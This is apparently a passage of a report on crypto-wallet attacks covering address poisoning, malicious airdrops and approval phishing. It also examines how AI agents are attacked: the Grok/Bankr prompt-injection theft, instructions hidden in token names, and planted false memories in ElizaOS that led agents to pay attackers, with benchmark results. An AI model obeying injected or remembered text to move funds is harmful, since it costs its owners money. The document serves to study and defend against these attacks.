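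Later in December 2025, one person lost nearly $50 million. The victim first sent a test payment of 50 USDT to the correct address. A transfer of 0.005 USDT then put a lookalike address into the victim's history, and the victim copied it and sent 49,999,950 USDT to the thief, according to ForkLog's *Investor Loses Nearly $50 Million in Address Poisoning Attack*. The main payment came about 26 minutes after the test, according to CoinGape's *Nearly $50M in USDT Stolen After Address Poisoning Scam*. DL News reported that the thief quickly laundered the money. The victim sent a message threatening criminal proceedings, but Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Crypto trader loses $50 million to address poisoning attack* reported that the thief's wallet showed no activity afterwards.

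Sending a small test payment first is common advice, and *Ethereum Crypto Wallets under Address Poisoning* (Guan and Li, 2025) recommends it. But a test confirms only the address it was sent to, so it doesn't protect a payer who then copies a different address from the transaction history. The test may even increase the risk, because attackers can see and imitate it before the larger payment follows.

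Something similar seems to have happened in May 2024. The victim sent 0.05 ether to the right address, possibly as a test, and about an hour later sent 1,155 WBTC, worth about $70 million, to a lookalike address. WBTC is a token linked to the price of bitcoin. Tsuchiya and colleagues cite a news report that the thief returned the money, which is unusual.

### How the attackers are funded

In *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (September 2026), Dau, Nguyen and colleagues examined transfers of ether and 100 leading tokens from November 2022 to May 2025 and identified mistaken payments. There were 4,209 of them, worth $166.31 million. That total is about twice the earlier figure for Ethereum, mainly because it includes the WBTC theft and covers more assets.

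Attackers use each lookalike address briefly but fund the operation from longer-lived addresses, which Dau and colleagues call "masters". A lookalike address that sends dust itself needs tokens to send and ether for the fee, and a master supplies both. In a typical fake-token transfer, the lookalike address needs no money because a master runs the contract and pays the fee. The researchers divided the attacks into 11 subtypes by details like these to work out which funder to look for in each.

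They found about 51,000 masters, of which only 7,508 took part in three or more funding or attack transactions. One master supported nearly 190,000 lookalike addresses. Other addresses, called distributors, supplied the masters with ether. Public exchange services, including FixedFloat (291 masters), ChangeNOW (132) and WhiteBIT (39), also funded some of them.

Masters often reuse the same software. In one group, 1,699 masters had created contracts with identical code and offered the same tip for processing their transactions. The study also traced about $38 million of the proceeds into Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where money came from, and $18 million into other public services.

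These findings suggest that investigators and exchanges could do more by focusing on the funders than on the lookalike addresses. Attackers used 6.5 million such addresses on Ethereum in the two years that Tsuchiya and colleagues studied, so blocking them one at a time would achieve little.

### How wallets warn their users

Most wallets do little to prevent these mistakes. In a 2025 study, Guan and Li tested 53 popular Ethereum wallets by staging an attack on their own address. They generated two addresses with the same first four and last four characters, used one for legitimate payments and the other for false ones, and checked what each wallet displayed.

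Seventeen wallets displayed no transfers, mostly because communication with their data providers failed. The other 36 all shortened the addresses, and none hid every false transfer. Sixteen displayed fake-token transfers, and six of those displayed all three kinds of false entry. Only Rabby labelled any of the false transfers as scams.

The researchers then tried to send money to two attackers' addresses. One was their own lookalike, which nobody had reported. The other was a notorious address that Etherscan had already flagged. The results were:

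- Three wallets (Bybit, Ctrl and OKX) displayed a clear warning, but only for the flagged address.
- Four wallets asked the user to confirm a payment to an unknown recipient.
- Four wallets mentioned that the recipient was unknown but did not ask for confirmation.
- The remaining 42 gave no warning for either address.

In the more realistic test, which used the new lookalike address, 44 of the 53 wallets gave no warning. The other nine showed only a message that the recipient was unknown. Users would see the same message when paying any new recipient, so they may learn to dismiss it, as office workers did with the banner about macros.

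A wallet could protect users better by checking whether a new recipient closely resembles an address in the user's history, which requires no list of known scammers. Guan and Li recommend this check. Eight wallet makers acknowledged the problems Guan and Li reported, and Phantom said it would hide all three kinds of false transfer. Enkrypt declined to add protection because the attack depends on human error.

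### When an agent makes the payment

An agent can avoid the mistake people make with shortened addresses, because ordinary code can instantly compare all 40 characters of two addresses. But the comparison helps only if the agent has a trustworthy address to compare with.

Suppose Maria tells her agent to pay the supplier the same amount as last month, and the agent looks up the address in her wallet's history. It may find a zero-value or fake-token entry that records a payment to an attacker. Attackers usually act within minutes of a real payment, so the false entry may also be the most recent. The agent could then copy the address accurately and send the money to the attacker.

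The agent's developer may also let false entries into its transaction history by accident. Guan and Li found that three wallets got their transaction data from Etherscan, but only one displayed all the fake-token transfers. The other two specified the genuine token's contract in their requests, so Etherscan left out the fakes. An agent that requests its history without specifying the contract could receive the fakes. A warning on a wallet's screen would not help an agent that signs payments through code.

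Agents that pay often may attract more lookalike-address attempts, because attackers already prefer active addresses. Dusting could also affect agents, because a Bitcoin wallet that automatically combines small coins may reveal which addresses belong to the agent's owner.

We infer these risks to agents from how the attacks work. Losses have been measured, but the ledger doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the payee, so we don't know how many of the victims were agents, if any. A small test in *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) gives a little direct evidence in agents' favour, since both models tested ignored a fake invoice containing a poisoned address. But an agent might be less suspicious of its own payment history than of an invoice from a stranger. Its owner can give it a checked list of payees so that it never has to take an address from the history.

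## Malicious airdrops and token approvals

An agent with a checked list of payees can still lose its assets by signing an approval. Attackers often get approvals from people by sending out worthless tokens as bait. The token's name or description contains a website address. The site offers to exchange the token for something valuable and prompts the owner to connect a wallet and sign a request. The owner expects to collect a reward, but the signature transfers the owner's existing assets or gives the attacker permission to take them.

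The harm comes from the signature, not from the token's arrival, so even an owner who visits the site normally loses nothing without signing. (A token that gives its holder new permissions, like the NFT in the Grok and Bankr theft, is a different matter.)

### The Uniswap phishing of July 2022

Uniswap is a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on smart contracts and trades with tokens its users have deposited. These users, called liquidity providers, receive a share of the trading fees. In Uniswap's third version, an NFT represents each deposit, and the owner can also use it as collateral for a loan, according to Blockworks. Anyone who gains control of the NFT can withdraw the deposit.

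On July 11, 2022, an attacker sent 400 units of a new token to each of about 74,000 wallets, according to CertiK's *Uniswap Phishing Incident Analysis*. The attacker had named the token after a website that imitated Uniswap's. CoinDesk (2022) reported counts of 73,399 and 74,800 addresses from Harry Denley, a security analyst at the wallet company MetaMask. Sending the tokens cost 8.5 ether in fees, then about $9,000, or 12 cents per wallet.

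The token also seemed to come from Uniswap. The security company Check Point found that the token's contract wrote false data into the transaction record, according to SC Media's *Uniswap hit by $8M phishing attack*. Fake-token transfers in address poisoning also rely on a contract's ability to write false data into that record.

Visitors to the website read that they could claim UNI, Uniswap's own token, in proportion to the tokens they had received. When they clicked to claim and confirmed in their wallets, they signed the NFT command that hands over a whole collection, in this case all their Uniswap deposits. CertiK found four transactions in which the attacker withdrew a total of 3,278 ether and 240 WBTC. One transaction accounted for more than three-quarters of the value. The attacker exchanged the WBTC for 4,295 ether, which brought the total to about 7,573 ether, and sent 7,500 of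 that to Tornado Cash.

Reports of the loss range from $8 million, in The Block's *Uniswap liquidity provider hacked for $8 million in phishing attack* (2022), to "more than $9 million", from the US tax agency's criminal investigators (IRS (2022)). CertiK gives $8.7 million, but its values for the ether and the WBTC add up to $8.3 million. A figure slightly above $8 million best fits that day's prices.

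Accounts differ on how many people lost money. The security firm PeckShield told The Block that the victim was a single liquidity provider, while Uniswap's statement referred to "some" providers. Both could be nearly right if one person lost most of the money. Either way, very few of the 74,000 recipients can have signed, yet the attacker took almost 900 times what the mailing cost.

The first public account of the theft was wrong. Changpeng Zhao, then head of the exchange Binance, posted that his staff had "detected a potential exploit on Uniswap V3" and that the hacker had stolen 4,295 ether so far. That matches the proceeds of the WBTC sale, so Binance had probably noticed the money moving before anyone worked out how the attacker got it. The security researcher samczsun corrected the claim within minutes, according to yyctrader's *Phishing Villain Targets Uniswap Users with Airdrop Grift*.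 Uniswap's inventor, Hayden Adams, then confirmed that the theft was phishing and "totally separate from the protocol". The Record's *Millions in cryptocurrency stolen in phishing attacks on Uniswap users* reports that Zhao later said he had checked with Uniswap and agreed.

The phishing endangered only users who had signed approvals, whereas a flaw in Uniswap's contracts could have put every deposit at risk. The contracts worked as designed, because the approvals they received were valid.

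The attack was easy to repeat. In September 2022, tens of thousands of addresses received a token whose name differed by one letter from that of the first token. The IRS traced the new contract's funding to a wallet directly connected to the one that had received the stolen money in July. It did not mention any losses from the second airdrop in its alert.

Later campaigns chose their recipients more carefully. Vanunu, Barda and Zaikin (2024), in *Check Point Research alerts on a new NFT airdrop campaign*, describe attackers who targeted holders of tokens from more than 100 popular projects. APE holders, for example, would receive what looked like an Ape NFT. The attackers could see on the public ledger which wallets held each token, so they could send the NFTs straight to those wallets without having the holders' email addresses.

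### Malicious NFTs at OpenSea

In 2021 several people reported on Twitter that they had lost everything in their wallets after receiving a gift on OpenSea, then the largest marketplace for NFTs. In *Check Point Research Prevents Theft of Crypto Wallets on OpenSea*, Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2021) investigated these reports and found a flaw that could explain the losses.

OpenSea accepted NFT artwork in SVG format, among others. An attacker could put an NFT with a malicious SVG image in a victim's collection without the victim doing anything. If the victim opened the image in a certain way, a script inside it ran on an OpenSea domain. The script could then open the victim's wallet software, ask to connect, and then request a signature on a payment to the attacker. OpenSea's users saw such pop-ups all the time, and these came from OpenSea's own domain.

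Check Point told OpenSea about the flaw on September 26, 2021, and OpenSea fixed it in less than an hour. The two companies then checked more image files together to make sure the fix covered every variant of the attack.

By Check Point's own account, the victim had to open the malicious NFT's image, connect a wallet and approve a transaction, and the last pop-up described what the transaction would do. Oded Vanunu, who leads this research at Check Point, therefore overstated the danger when he said the method could steal wallets "simply by sending a malicious NFT".

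OpenSea said it could not identify any case of someone exploiting the flaw. One victim told Check Point that he had interacted with an airdropped NFT before his wallet was emptied, but that doesn't show that the NFT exploited the flaw. He could have followed a link to a phishing site, as the Uniswap victims did.

Rarible, an NFT marketplace that had more than two million users, had a similar problem to OpenSea's. In April 2022, Zaikin, Barda and Vanunu (2022) reported in *Check Point Research detects vulnerability in the Rarible NFT marketplace* that attackers could take over a user's wallet by getting the user to click on a malicious NFT. Rarible fixed the flaw, as OpenSea had done.

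### How much people lose

Scam Sniffer's *2025 Crypto Phishing Losses Fall 83% to $84 Million* covers thefts through phishing websites that get visitors to sign harmful requests. The company counts only cases it can trace on Ethereum and compatible networks, so its totals are lower bounds.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total stolen | $295 million | $494 million | $83.85 million |
| Victims | 324,000 | 332,000 | 106,106 |
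| Average loss | $910 | $1,488 | $790 |
| Largest theft | $24.05 million | $55.48 million | $6.5 million |
| Thefts of $1 million or more | 13 | 30 | 11 |

The large fall in 2025 may not last. Losses within the year rose and fell with the market, and were highest in the quarter when the price of ether rose most. Scam Sniffer also suggests that some thieves have moved to stealing private keys or deceiving selected individuals, and its figures don't include those thefts.

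Figures for 2026 support that suggestion. CertiK's *Hack3D* puts phishing losses in the first half of the year at $366.3 million in 63 incidents. Incidents fell by more than half from a year earlier, but losses fell by only 11%, and four incidents made up about 85% of the losses. These numbers can't be compared directly with Scam Sniffer's, because CertiK includes every kind of phishing and records far fewer cases. Neither company separates victims by how they reached the attacker, so the share due to airdrops is unknown.

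ScamWatchHQ's *Operation Atlantic* describes a joint British, American and Canadian police operation against approval phishing in March 2026. The operation identified more than 20,000 victims and froze over $12 million.

Three of the 11 largest thefts of 2025, worth $8.72 million in total, used permits. A permit is an approval that the owner gives by signing a message instead of sending a transaction, so the owner pays no fee and the approval does not appear on the ledger until someone uses it. Another three thefts used ordinary approvals, and two were plain transfers. Two more used a recently introduced Ethereum feature that lets a single signature authorise several operations. In the remaining theft, in July 2025, a thief took $1.23 million in Uniswap deposits with the same NFT command as in 2022.

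### What wallets do about it

Many wallets hide tokens they don't recognise so that owners don't see malicious airdrops. But this also hides genuine new tokens, and an owner who looks for a real airdrop may find a malicious one beside it. Hiding tokens also doesn't help when the phishing link arrives by email or in an advertisement.

Blocklists warn people who try to connect a wallet to a known phishing site, but somebody has to identify the site first, and the one in the Uniswap attack was only four days old. A blocklist would not have helped against the OpenSea flaw, because the requests came from a legitimate domain. This problem may be growing. Guan, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Designing Wallet-Based User Intervention for Approval Phishing Mitigation* that attackers increasingly hijack real websites, which leaves the wallet as the last line of defence.

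Guan and colleagues propose four changes to wallets, including a suggested spending cap on each approval and a warning about the address being approved. A cap would limit the damage from an ordinary token approval, but it would not have helped the Uniswap victims, because the NFT approval command has no amount to cap.

Another approach is to make the request readable. Wallets have often displayed requests as strings of hexadecimal characters, and people have signed them without knowing what they meant. In May 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network's development, launched a standard called Clear Signing to replace these strings with plain descriptions. Anyone can submit a description of what a contract's commands do, independent reviewers can vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet chooses which reviewers to trust, as Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches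 Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits* explains. The hardware wallet maker Ledger developed the format for the descriptions, and its *ERC-7730 Standard* emphasises that Clear Signing changes only what the owner sees, not the transaction.

A clear description might well have stopped the Uniswap theft. The victims were using Uniswap's genuine NFT contract, which reviewers could have described in advance, and someone expecting a reward would probably hesitate if asked to hand over all their deposits. But contracts without descriptions remain unreadable, and the research firm Four Pillars points out that coverage depends on voluntary participation. Even an accurate description doesn't reveal whether the person receiving the approval is honest, and people who sign many requests may stop reading them.

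Transaction simulation runs a transaction on a copy of the ledger and shows the owner the result before they sign. This works well for a plain transfer, because the owner can see their balance fall. An approval moves nothing when the owner signs it, so it will look harmless in a simulation that reports only changes in balances. The wallet needs to report new permissions as well. Permits are even harder to check, because the owner signs a message and there is no transaction to simulate yet.

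Owners can also revoke approvals they no longer need, or give them an expiry date. This protects against misuse months later, for example if hackers break into a service that holds an approval. It does little against a thief who withdraws the money within minutes, and nothing against a plain transfer, which leaves no approval to revoke. Two of the largest thefts of 2025 were transfers, and they cost their victims $4.87 million.

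### Token text that an agent reads

An agent that checks its wallet may read the name of every token in it. If a name contains a web address and the agent can browse, the agent may visit the site to claim a reward, much as a person would. A name can also contain an instruction to the model to make a payment. If the agent follows the instruction and can sign transactions, the attacker doesn't need a phishing site.

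In a 2026 survey, Mao and colleagues identify token names, contract descriptions and transaction memos as places where attackers can put instructions for an agent. They consider token metadata particularly vulnerable, along with Ethereum's naming system, which lets people use readable names in place of addresses. They also describe 12 routes by which a weakness in one part of an agent can cause harm in another, and regard the route from injected text to a signed transaction as one of the four most immediate risks.

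The evidence for the token version of this attack is thin. Mao and colleagues cite only one paper for it, Acharya's 2025 work on securing agents' payments, and document no theft by token metadata alone. They also mention the method when drawing lessons from past attacks, but that discussion combines real incidents with constructed scenarios.

The review found no case of such a theft in 142 works selected from database searches and other sources. This is notable given the review's breadth, but a literature search could have missed thefts that nobody had written about. A theft of this kind could also be hard to recognise, because the ledger would show a valid signature but not the text that persuaded the agent to sign. The danger is plausible, since models can follow instructions in other material they read, but the review can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

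The text may also affect an agent's later decisions, because some agents save records of past transactions and consult them. Mao and colleagues warn that an attacker could add false information to this memory by sending a transaction with misleading text attached, and that the agent's behaviour might then change too gradually for its owner to notice. They recommend restricting which sources can add to the memory, labelling each entry with its origin, and regularly comparing the entries with the ledger.

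The survey also compares ways to keep an agent's decisions sound. Filtering the input takes few resources, but Mao and colleagues warn that a strict filter may discard real information, such as a headline about a market crash. They consider it more robust to check each proposed action against a policy before the agent carries it out, though this takes time. These are their judgements, not test results. They note that benchmarks for financial agents don't yet combine irreversible payments, dealings between agents and slow manipulation.

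Some of the wallets' defences need changes to protect an agent. As with payment histories, the developer has to filter the list of holdings that the agent receives, not just the list shown on the wallet's screen. A readable signing request won't help if the model reading it is already following the attacker's instructions.

Developers can write simple code that checks each token's contract address against the owner's list, a task most people would find tedious. The code passes the model only the listed tokens, under names the owner has chosen, so the model never sees what a stranger has called a token. The owner may miss an occasional genuine airdrop, but can still claim it by hand.

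## The Grok and Bankr theft of May 2026

Hiding unfamiliar tokens from a model doesn't help if other software treats those tokens as permissions. On May 4, 2026, a thief took 3 billion DRB tokens, worth between $150,000 and $200,000, from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X. The thief didn't need to steal a key or break into an account. By most accounts, the thief first sent the wallet an NFT that gave it new privileges. The thief then posted an encoded message, Grok decoded it in a public reply, and a payment bot called Bankr treated the reply as an order.

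### How Grok came to have a wallet

Bankr is an AI agent that trades cryptocurrency on plain-language instructions, which people give on its website, on Telegram or by tagging @bankrbot in a post on X. It can swap tokens, send them to other people and launch new ones. Its main network is Base, a low-cost blockchain built on Ethereum.

Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr as saying that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet" and that Bankr itself holds no keys. Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said nobody at xAI administered the wallet.

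Privy, a company that provides wallets tied to social media logins, signs the payments. According to HivemindOS's *Bankr Documentation*, a third-party copy of Bankr's own documents, Privy does this on the user's behalf, and users can't export the key. So in practice, the wallet pays whenever Bankr accepts a post as an order from the wallet's owner. This is fairly safe for most accounts, because only the owner can post from them. But Grok's account replies to members of the public, so strangers can influence what it posts without logging in.

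The money in the wallet came from a token that Grok had named. On March 7, 2025, an X user asked Grok to suggest a name for a new token, and Grok proposed DebtReliefBot (DRB). The user launched it through Bankr (Peaster, 2025, *The Bankr $DRB Surge*). Within three days, DRB had a total market value of $38 million.

Bankr had launched DRB with a service called Clanker, which puts a new token's entire supply up for trading on Uniswap and gives its creator a share of the trading fees. Grok counted as the creator, so its wallet received DRB and ether whenever people traded the token. mleejr wrote in *Grok’s Million Dollar Moment is Loading* that by the end of March the fees were approaching a million dollars and the wallet held about 1.2% of all DRB. The theft took 3% of the total supply, which Bitquery's *DRB (DebtReliefBot) Token on Base* lists as 100 billion, so the wallet's holding had more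 than doubled by the time of the theft.

### The first theft and the block on Grok

The first theft from this wallet happened on the day DRB launched. Peaster reports that a user manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ether in trading fees. The Bankr team responded by making Bankr ignore Grok, and announced that this was to protect Grok's future fees.

A few weeks later, mleejr pointed out that only the login details of Grok's X account protected the wallet, and asked whether xAI would keep that account secure. A break-in was a reasonable worry, although neither the earlier thief nor the later one needed the login.

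0xDeployer said after the second theft that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had a hardcoded rule to ignore Grok's replies, so that an attacker could not use one language model to pass instructions to another. Bankr's developers later rewrote the agent without carrying the rule over. 0xDeployer doesn't appear to have said when the rewrite happened, so it is unclear how long the wallet was exposed.

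### What happened on May 4

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft in four steps:

1. A Bankr Club Membership NFT in Grok's wallet gave the wallet wider privileges with Bankr.
2. The attacker posted a message on X that contained a payment order in Morse code.
3. Grok replied in public with the order in plain English, including the tag that alerts @bankrbot.
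4. Bankr accepted the reply as a valid order and sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker.

The last step, the transfer, is the best documented. Bankr's account announced it on X, and it appears in block 45,543,997 on Base, according to John in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*. The attacker soon moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. The attacker's X account disappeared within minutes.

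The ledger doesn't record why Bankr made the payment. The attacker deleted the message, and no one is known to have saved a copy first. The Morse code detail comes from posts by other people at the time, and John mentions Morse code only as a trick used in similar attacks. Bankr's statement does confirm that a prompt injection got Grok to issue a transfer instruction.

Bankr advertises a security layer that checks every transaction for prompt injection and other dangers. If this check already existed in May, it failed, perhaps because the order showed few signs of prompt injection by the time it reached Bankr. Grok had turned it into an ordinary request to send tokens, much like the ones Bankr receives from its customers.

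### Where the accounts differ

Estimates of the loss range from $150,000 to $200,000 because they use different prices for the same number of tokens. The thief may have received less than $150,000, because selling 3% of a token's supply at once tends to push its price down.

Bankr said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that it would discuss the remaining 20%, worth roughly $30,000 to $40,000, with DRB's community. AMBCrypto puts the share returned at 80% to 88% and reports that the attacker repaid in ether and USDC. Because the attacker did not return the DRB, the percentage depends on the price used to value the stolen tokens, which may explain the range.

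Accounts also differ on why the attacker returned part of the money. Some reports describe the part the attacker kept as an informal reward for finding a bug. A group called the DRB Task Force considers the incident theft, and told BeInCrypto that the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. If that is right, the recovery owed a lot to luck, since a more careful thief might have stayed anonymous.

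Most accounts say the attacker sent the membership NFT to Grok's wallet. John attributes this claim to an X user called Jeremybtc, and *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026) repeats it. Grok's own account also connected the theft to the NFT's arrival, but this is weak evidence because the chatbot may have been summarising other people's posts. CryptoSlate instead writes that the attacker "identified" the NFT in the wallet beforehand, which suggests that it was already there.

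The ledger records every transfer of an NFT, so it could settle whether the attacker sent this one, but none of these accounts cites the transaction. The answer matters for judging the attacker's planning. It matters little for judging the defence, because the NFT was probably a gift whether or not the attacker sent it, given that nobody at xAI was running the wallet.

### A membership that anyone could give

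To check for a membership NFT, software queries the NFT's contract for the number of units an address holds and grants the benefit if the number is at least one. This check doesn't cover who put the NFT there or whether the wallet's owner wants the benefit, so an NFT sent by a stranger unlocks the benefit just as a purchased one does.

It isn't clear which privileges the Bankr NFT added. Rivera Campos writes that it let the wallet bypass limits on transfers and swaps, while BeInCrypto writes that it activated the agent's full transfer capabilities. According to the copy of Bankr's documents at HivemindOS, which dates from after the theft, even free users can make transfers on Bankr's website, but @bankrbot silently ignores posts on X from anyone without a paid plan. If similar rules applied in May, a simpler explanation is that the NFT made Bankr respond to Grok at all.

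It is also unclear whether the NFT conferred membership. Bankr's undated help page now describes the original Club NFTs as commemorative and tells users to subscribe for $20 a month instead. But when the company was preparing the Club in March 2025, Peaster described it as a membership programme based on 1,000 NFTs, so the NFTs probably did confer membership at first. If Bankr changed the rule after the theft, it has closed this route. If it changed the rule earlier, the NFT can't have worked as the press described.

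A service can avoid the problem by requiring the owner to log in and claim any new privilege in a separate step. An unsolicited NFT would then grant no privilege until the owner claimed it. CryptoSlate similarly recommends a separate review whenever a wallet gains new capabilities.

### What Bankr changed

Bankr restored the block on Grok's account in a stricter form. 0xDeployer also pointed owners of agent wallets to three optional controls:

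- They can restrict an API key, a password that lets other software use Bankr, to particular internet addresses.
- They can limit what each API key is allowed to do.
- They can stop Bankr from acting on replies posted on X.

Only the last of these would have stopped the theft, because the order came through X, not through an API key. But somebody has to switch that control on, and nobody at xAI was looking after Grok's wallet. The setting would probably have stayed off, as Office's optional macro protection did in many companies before Microsoft made it the default.

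Bankr's current default spending limits would help more. According to Bankr's *Protecting Your Account*, the company now rejects any transaction above $500, and any that would bring the wallet's total spending in 24 hours above $500, unless the owner changes the limits. The limits apply to orders from every source, including X. At $500 a day, a thief would have needed almost a year to take $174,000 worth of DRB. Owners can also restrict payments to a list of approved recipients, but that setting is off by default.

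Two details make these limits harder to evade. If a limit is on and Bankr can't find a price for the token, it rejects the transaction, which matters for obscure tokens like DRB. The owner also has to log in to the website to change a limit, so an agent with only an API key can't raise its own.

The change that added these limits to Bankr's public guidance is undated, so it's unclear whether the limits were a response to the theft. They can't have applied to Grok's wallet in their present form on May 4, because the transfer was worth at least 300 times the limit.

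### Which single change would have stopped the transfer

People have blamed the theft on the model, the membership rule and Bankr's practice of acting on Grok's instructions. A useful test of each explanation is whether the transfer would still have gone through if that factor alone had been different.

AMBCrypto blames the AI's behaviour rather than a flaw in code, and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* also emphasises how the AI interpreted the message. This attempt would have failed if Grok had refused to decode the message. But decoding a puzzle is an ordinary request for a chatbot, and the reply was harmless until Bankr acted on it. To protect the wallet through Grok's behaviour alone, xAI would have had to ensure that Grok never wrote a sentence Bankr could read as an order, however a stranger phrased the request. No known training method is that reliable,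 and an attacker who fails can try again with a different message.

It isn't clear that Grok followed a planted instruction. If Rivera Campos is right that the attacker asked for a translation, Grok did what the person talking to it had asked. Bankr mistook a stranger's words for its customer's, so Grok's reply was in effect the hostile item.

If the NFT worked as reported, requiring the owner to claim the membership might have prevented this theft, because Bankr would have refused the transfer or ignored the reply. But the theft of March 2025 took place before Bankr Club launched, so the underlying weakness didn't depend on the club. The wallet would also have been vulnerable if xAI had bought a membership for its own purposes.

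The block on Grok's replies would have stopped the transfer whatever Grok wrote and whatever NFTs were in the wallet. This fits the wallet's history, as it lost money on its first day, when there was no block, and again after the block disappeared, with no reported theft in between. Two thefts are weak evidence on their own, but the mechanism is simple enough to leave little doubt. Bankr's misplaced trust in Grok therefore seems the best diagnosis, and 0xDeployer's explanation supports it. This also makes AMBCrypto's contrast between AI behaviour and code misleading, because a missing rule in Bankr's code let the order through.

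However, the block covers only one account. Bankr creates a wallet for any X account that interacts with it, and other accounts may also belong to chatbots that answer strangers. Bankr correctly identified the account that posted the order but wrongly assumed that the account's owner wanted the payment. A valid signature doesn't prove that the owner intended a payment either, but here the error came one step earlier, before anything was signed.

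A more general rule would let text from another agent propose a payment but never authorise one. The owner would have to authorise it by a route that strangers can't influence, such as a login on Bankr's website. Confirmation on X would not have been enough, because Grok's account would have had to give it. Under this rule, a wallet that nobody administers could make no payments. That seems right for Grok's wallet, which had no owner whose wishes Bankr could have been carrying out.

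Bankr's developers understood the danger 14 months before the theft and had a working defence, but lost it by accident. An automated test, run before the new version was released, could have prevented this by posting a payment order from a simulated Grok account and checking that no money moved.

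## False records: ElizaOS memory and the Lobstar Wilde transfer

Bankr was wrong about who had given an order, but an agent can also be wrong about its own past, such as what its owner told it last week or where its tokens came from. It may then pay the wrong person or the wrong amount. In 2025 researchers deliberately caused this kind of error in ElizaOS, a framework for building cryptocurrency agents. In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde made the same kind of error without any attacker, and gave a stranger tokens worth hundreds of thousands of dollars on paper.

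### How ElizaOS remembers

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. An agent seems to remember because its software saves text and later puts some of it back into the model's context. If the saved text is false, it can mislead the model every time the software retrieves it.

ElizaOS is open-source software that connects a model to services such as Discord, X and blockchain wallets through plugins. In early 2025 agents built with it managed over $25 million, according to Patlan and colleagues. The version they studied stored the conversation history from every user, app and session in one database. It regularly included parts of this history in the model's context, whichever service the agent was using. This helped the agent learn from earlier mistakes, but it also let one person's message affect what the agent did for another.

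In ElizaOS, a plugin held the private keys and signed transactions, so no prompt could make the model reveal them. But the plugin made whatever transfer the model requested, without checking separately that the user wanted it.

### From Discord to X

The researchers began with an ordinary prompt injection. They gave an agent a wallet and an X account, then asked it for 0.001 ether in a reply on X. The agent paid, first on a test network and then with real ether. Next they labelled all text from X as untrusted data and told the model not to act on it, which stopped the attack. But if the owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel, none of the prompt-based defences the researchers tried on X worked. That payment was in the shared history, and they think it made the malicious request look normal.

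The researchers then planted a false history by sending the agent a Discord message that contained made-up earlier conversation and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question, so nothing looked wrong, but ElizaOS saved the whole message. When a different user later asked the agent on X to send ether, the agent sent it to the researchers' address. A transaction on the test network confirms the transfer.

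In the paper's notation, an ordinary injection changes *d*, the external data, while this attack changes *h*, the history. A developer who labels everything in *d* as untrusted may leave *h* unlabelled. Checking the second user's message wouldn't help either, because that message is genuine.

The researchers also wrote a false instruction directly into an agent's database. The agent, running on a test version of another blockchain, then sent a user's transfer to an address the user had not given. This attack requires database access, which is harder to get, though many ElizaOS agents kept their data with online storage services.

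ChatGPT had a related weakness in 2024. Schneier's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* describes how a researcher planted false memories that made the Mac app send everything the user typed and every reply to a server he chose. The user only had to ask ChatGPT to view a link to a malicious image. Those memories affected one person's account, but a false record in ElizaOS could affect everyone the agent served.

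### What the benchmark measured

Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark, CrAIBench, to compare false memories with ordinary injections. It has 135 multi-step tasks, such as checking the price of ether and placing a suitable order, and 564 attacks on those tasks. The attacks are designed to change things such as a payment's recipient or the agent's vote in an online organisation. The researchers ran each attack in two forms, one with the hostile text in material that the agent fetched with a tool and the other with it in a memory that the software retrieved for the task.

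They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with three sets of instructions. One was a standard set, one warned about harmful instructions, and one told the agent to get the user's confirmation before any financial transaction. All three also marked retrieved text as data. Pooling the published results for the four models gives these rates:

| Instructions | Successful injections | Successful false memories | Tasks completed without an attack |
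|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53% | 85% | 87% |
| Security warning | 25% | 71% | 87% |
| Confirmation required | 9% | 49% | 35% |

Requiring confirmation was less effective than it looks, since some attacks probably failed only because the agents did very little. Agents with this rule completed about a third of their ordinary tasks, presumably because the benchmark had no user to confirm anything.

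The strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resisted almost all ordinary injections but acted on 55% of the false memories. All four models are now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. The gap between the two kinds of attack is more informative, but the benchmark starts with the false memory already in place, so it doesn't measure how hard it is to plant one. A published transcript also shows the retrieved memory in a message labelled as coming from the user. Models learn to follow such messages, so the label may account for part of the gap.

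The pattern was similar outside cryptocurrency. In tests on nine web-browsing tasks, ordinary prompt injections and false entries in an agent's history could both get the agent to leak a user's name, date of birth and address. Warnings and labels stopped most of the ordinary injections, but a single false history entry still worked in some cases.

### Which defences held up

Further training was the most effective defence, while prompt-based defences stopped only about 30% of attacks. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 ordinary requests. Of 121 attacks, 103 (85.1%) succeeded before the training and two (1.7%) after it. The trained model still completed 87.1% of tasks when nobody attacked it. But each of these tasks took a single step, and d’Oleire Uquillas cautions in *When Your AI Assistant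 Gets Gaslit* that the improvement may not carry over to more complex work.

Patlan and colleagues were less enthusiastic about controls outside the model. They considered an allowlist of addresses impractical for people who often pay new recipients, and thought manual confirmation should be a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation. Despite these drawbacks, an allowlist works regardless of what the model remembers, and it is little inconvenience to an owner who pays the same few people. Confirmation is weaker because, as d’Oleire Uquillas notes, an agent may ask for permission while still filling in the attacker's address, so the owner has to check the address as well as the amount.

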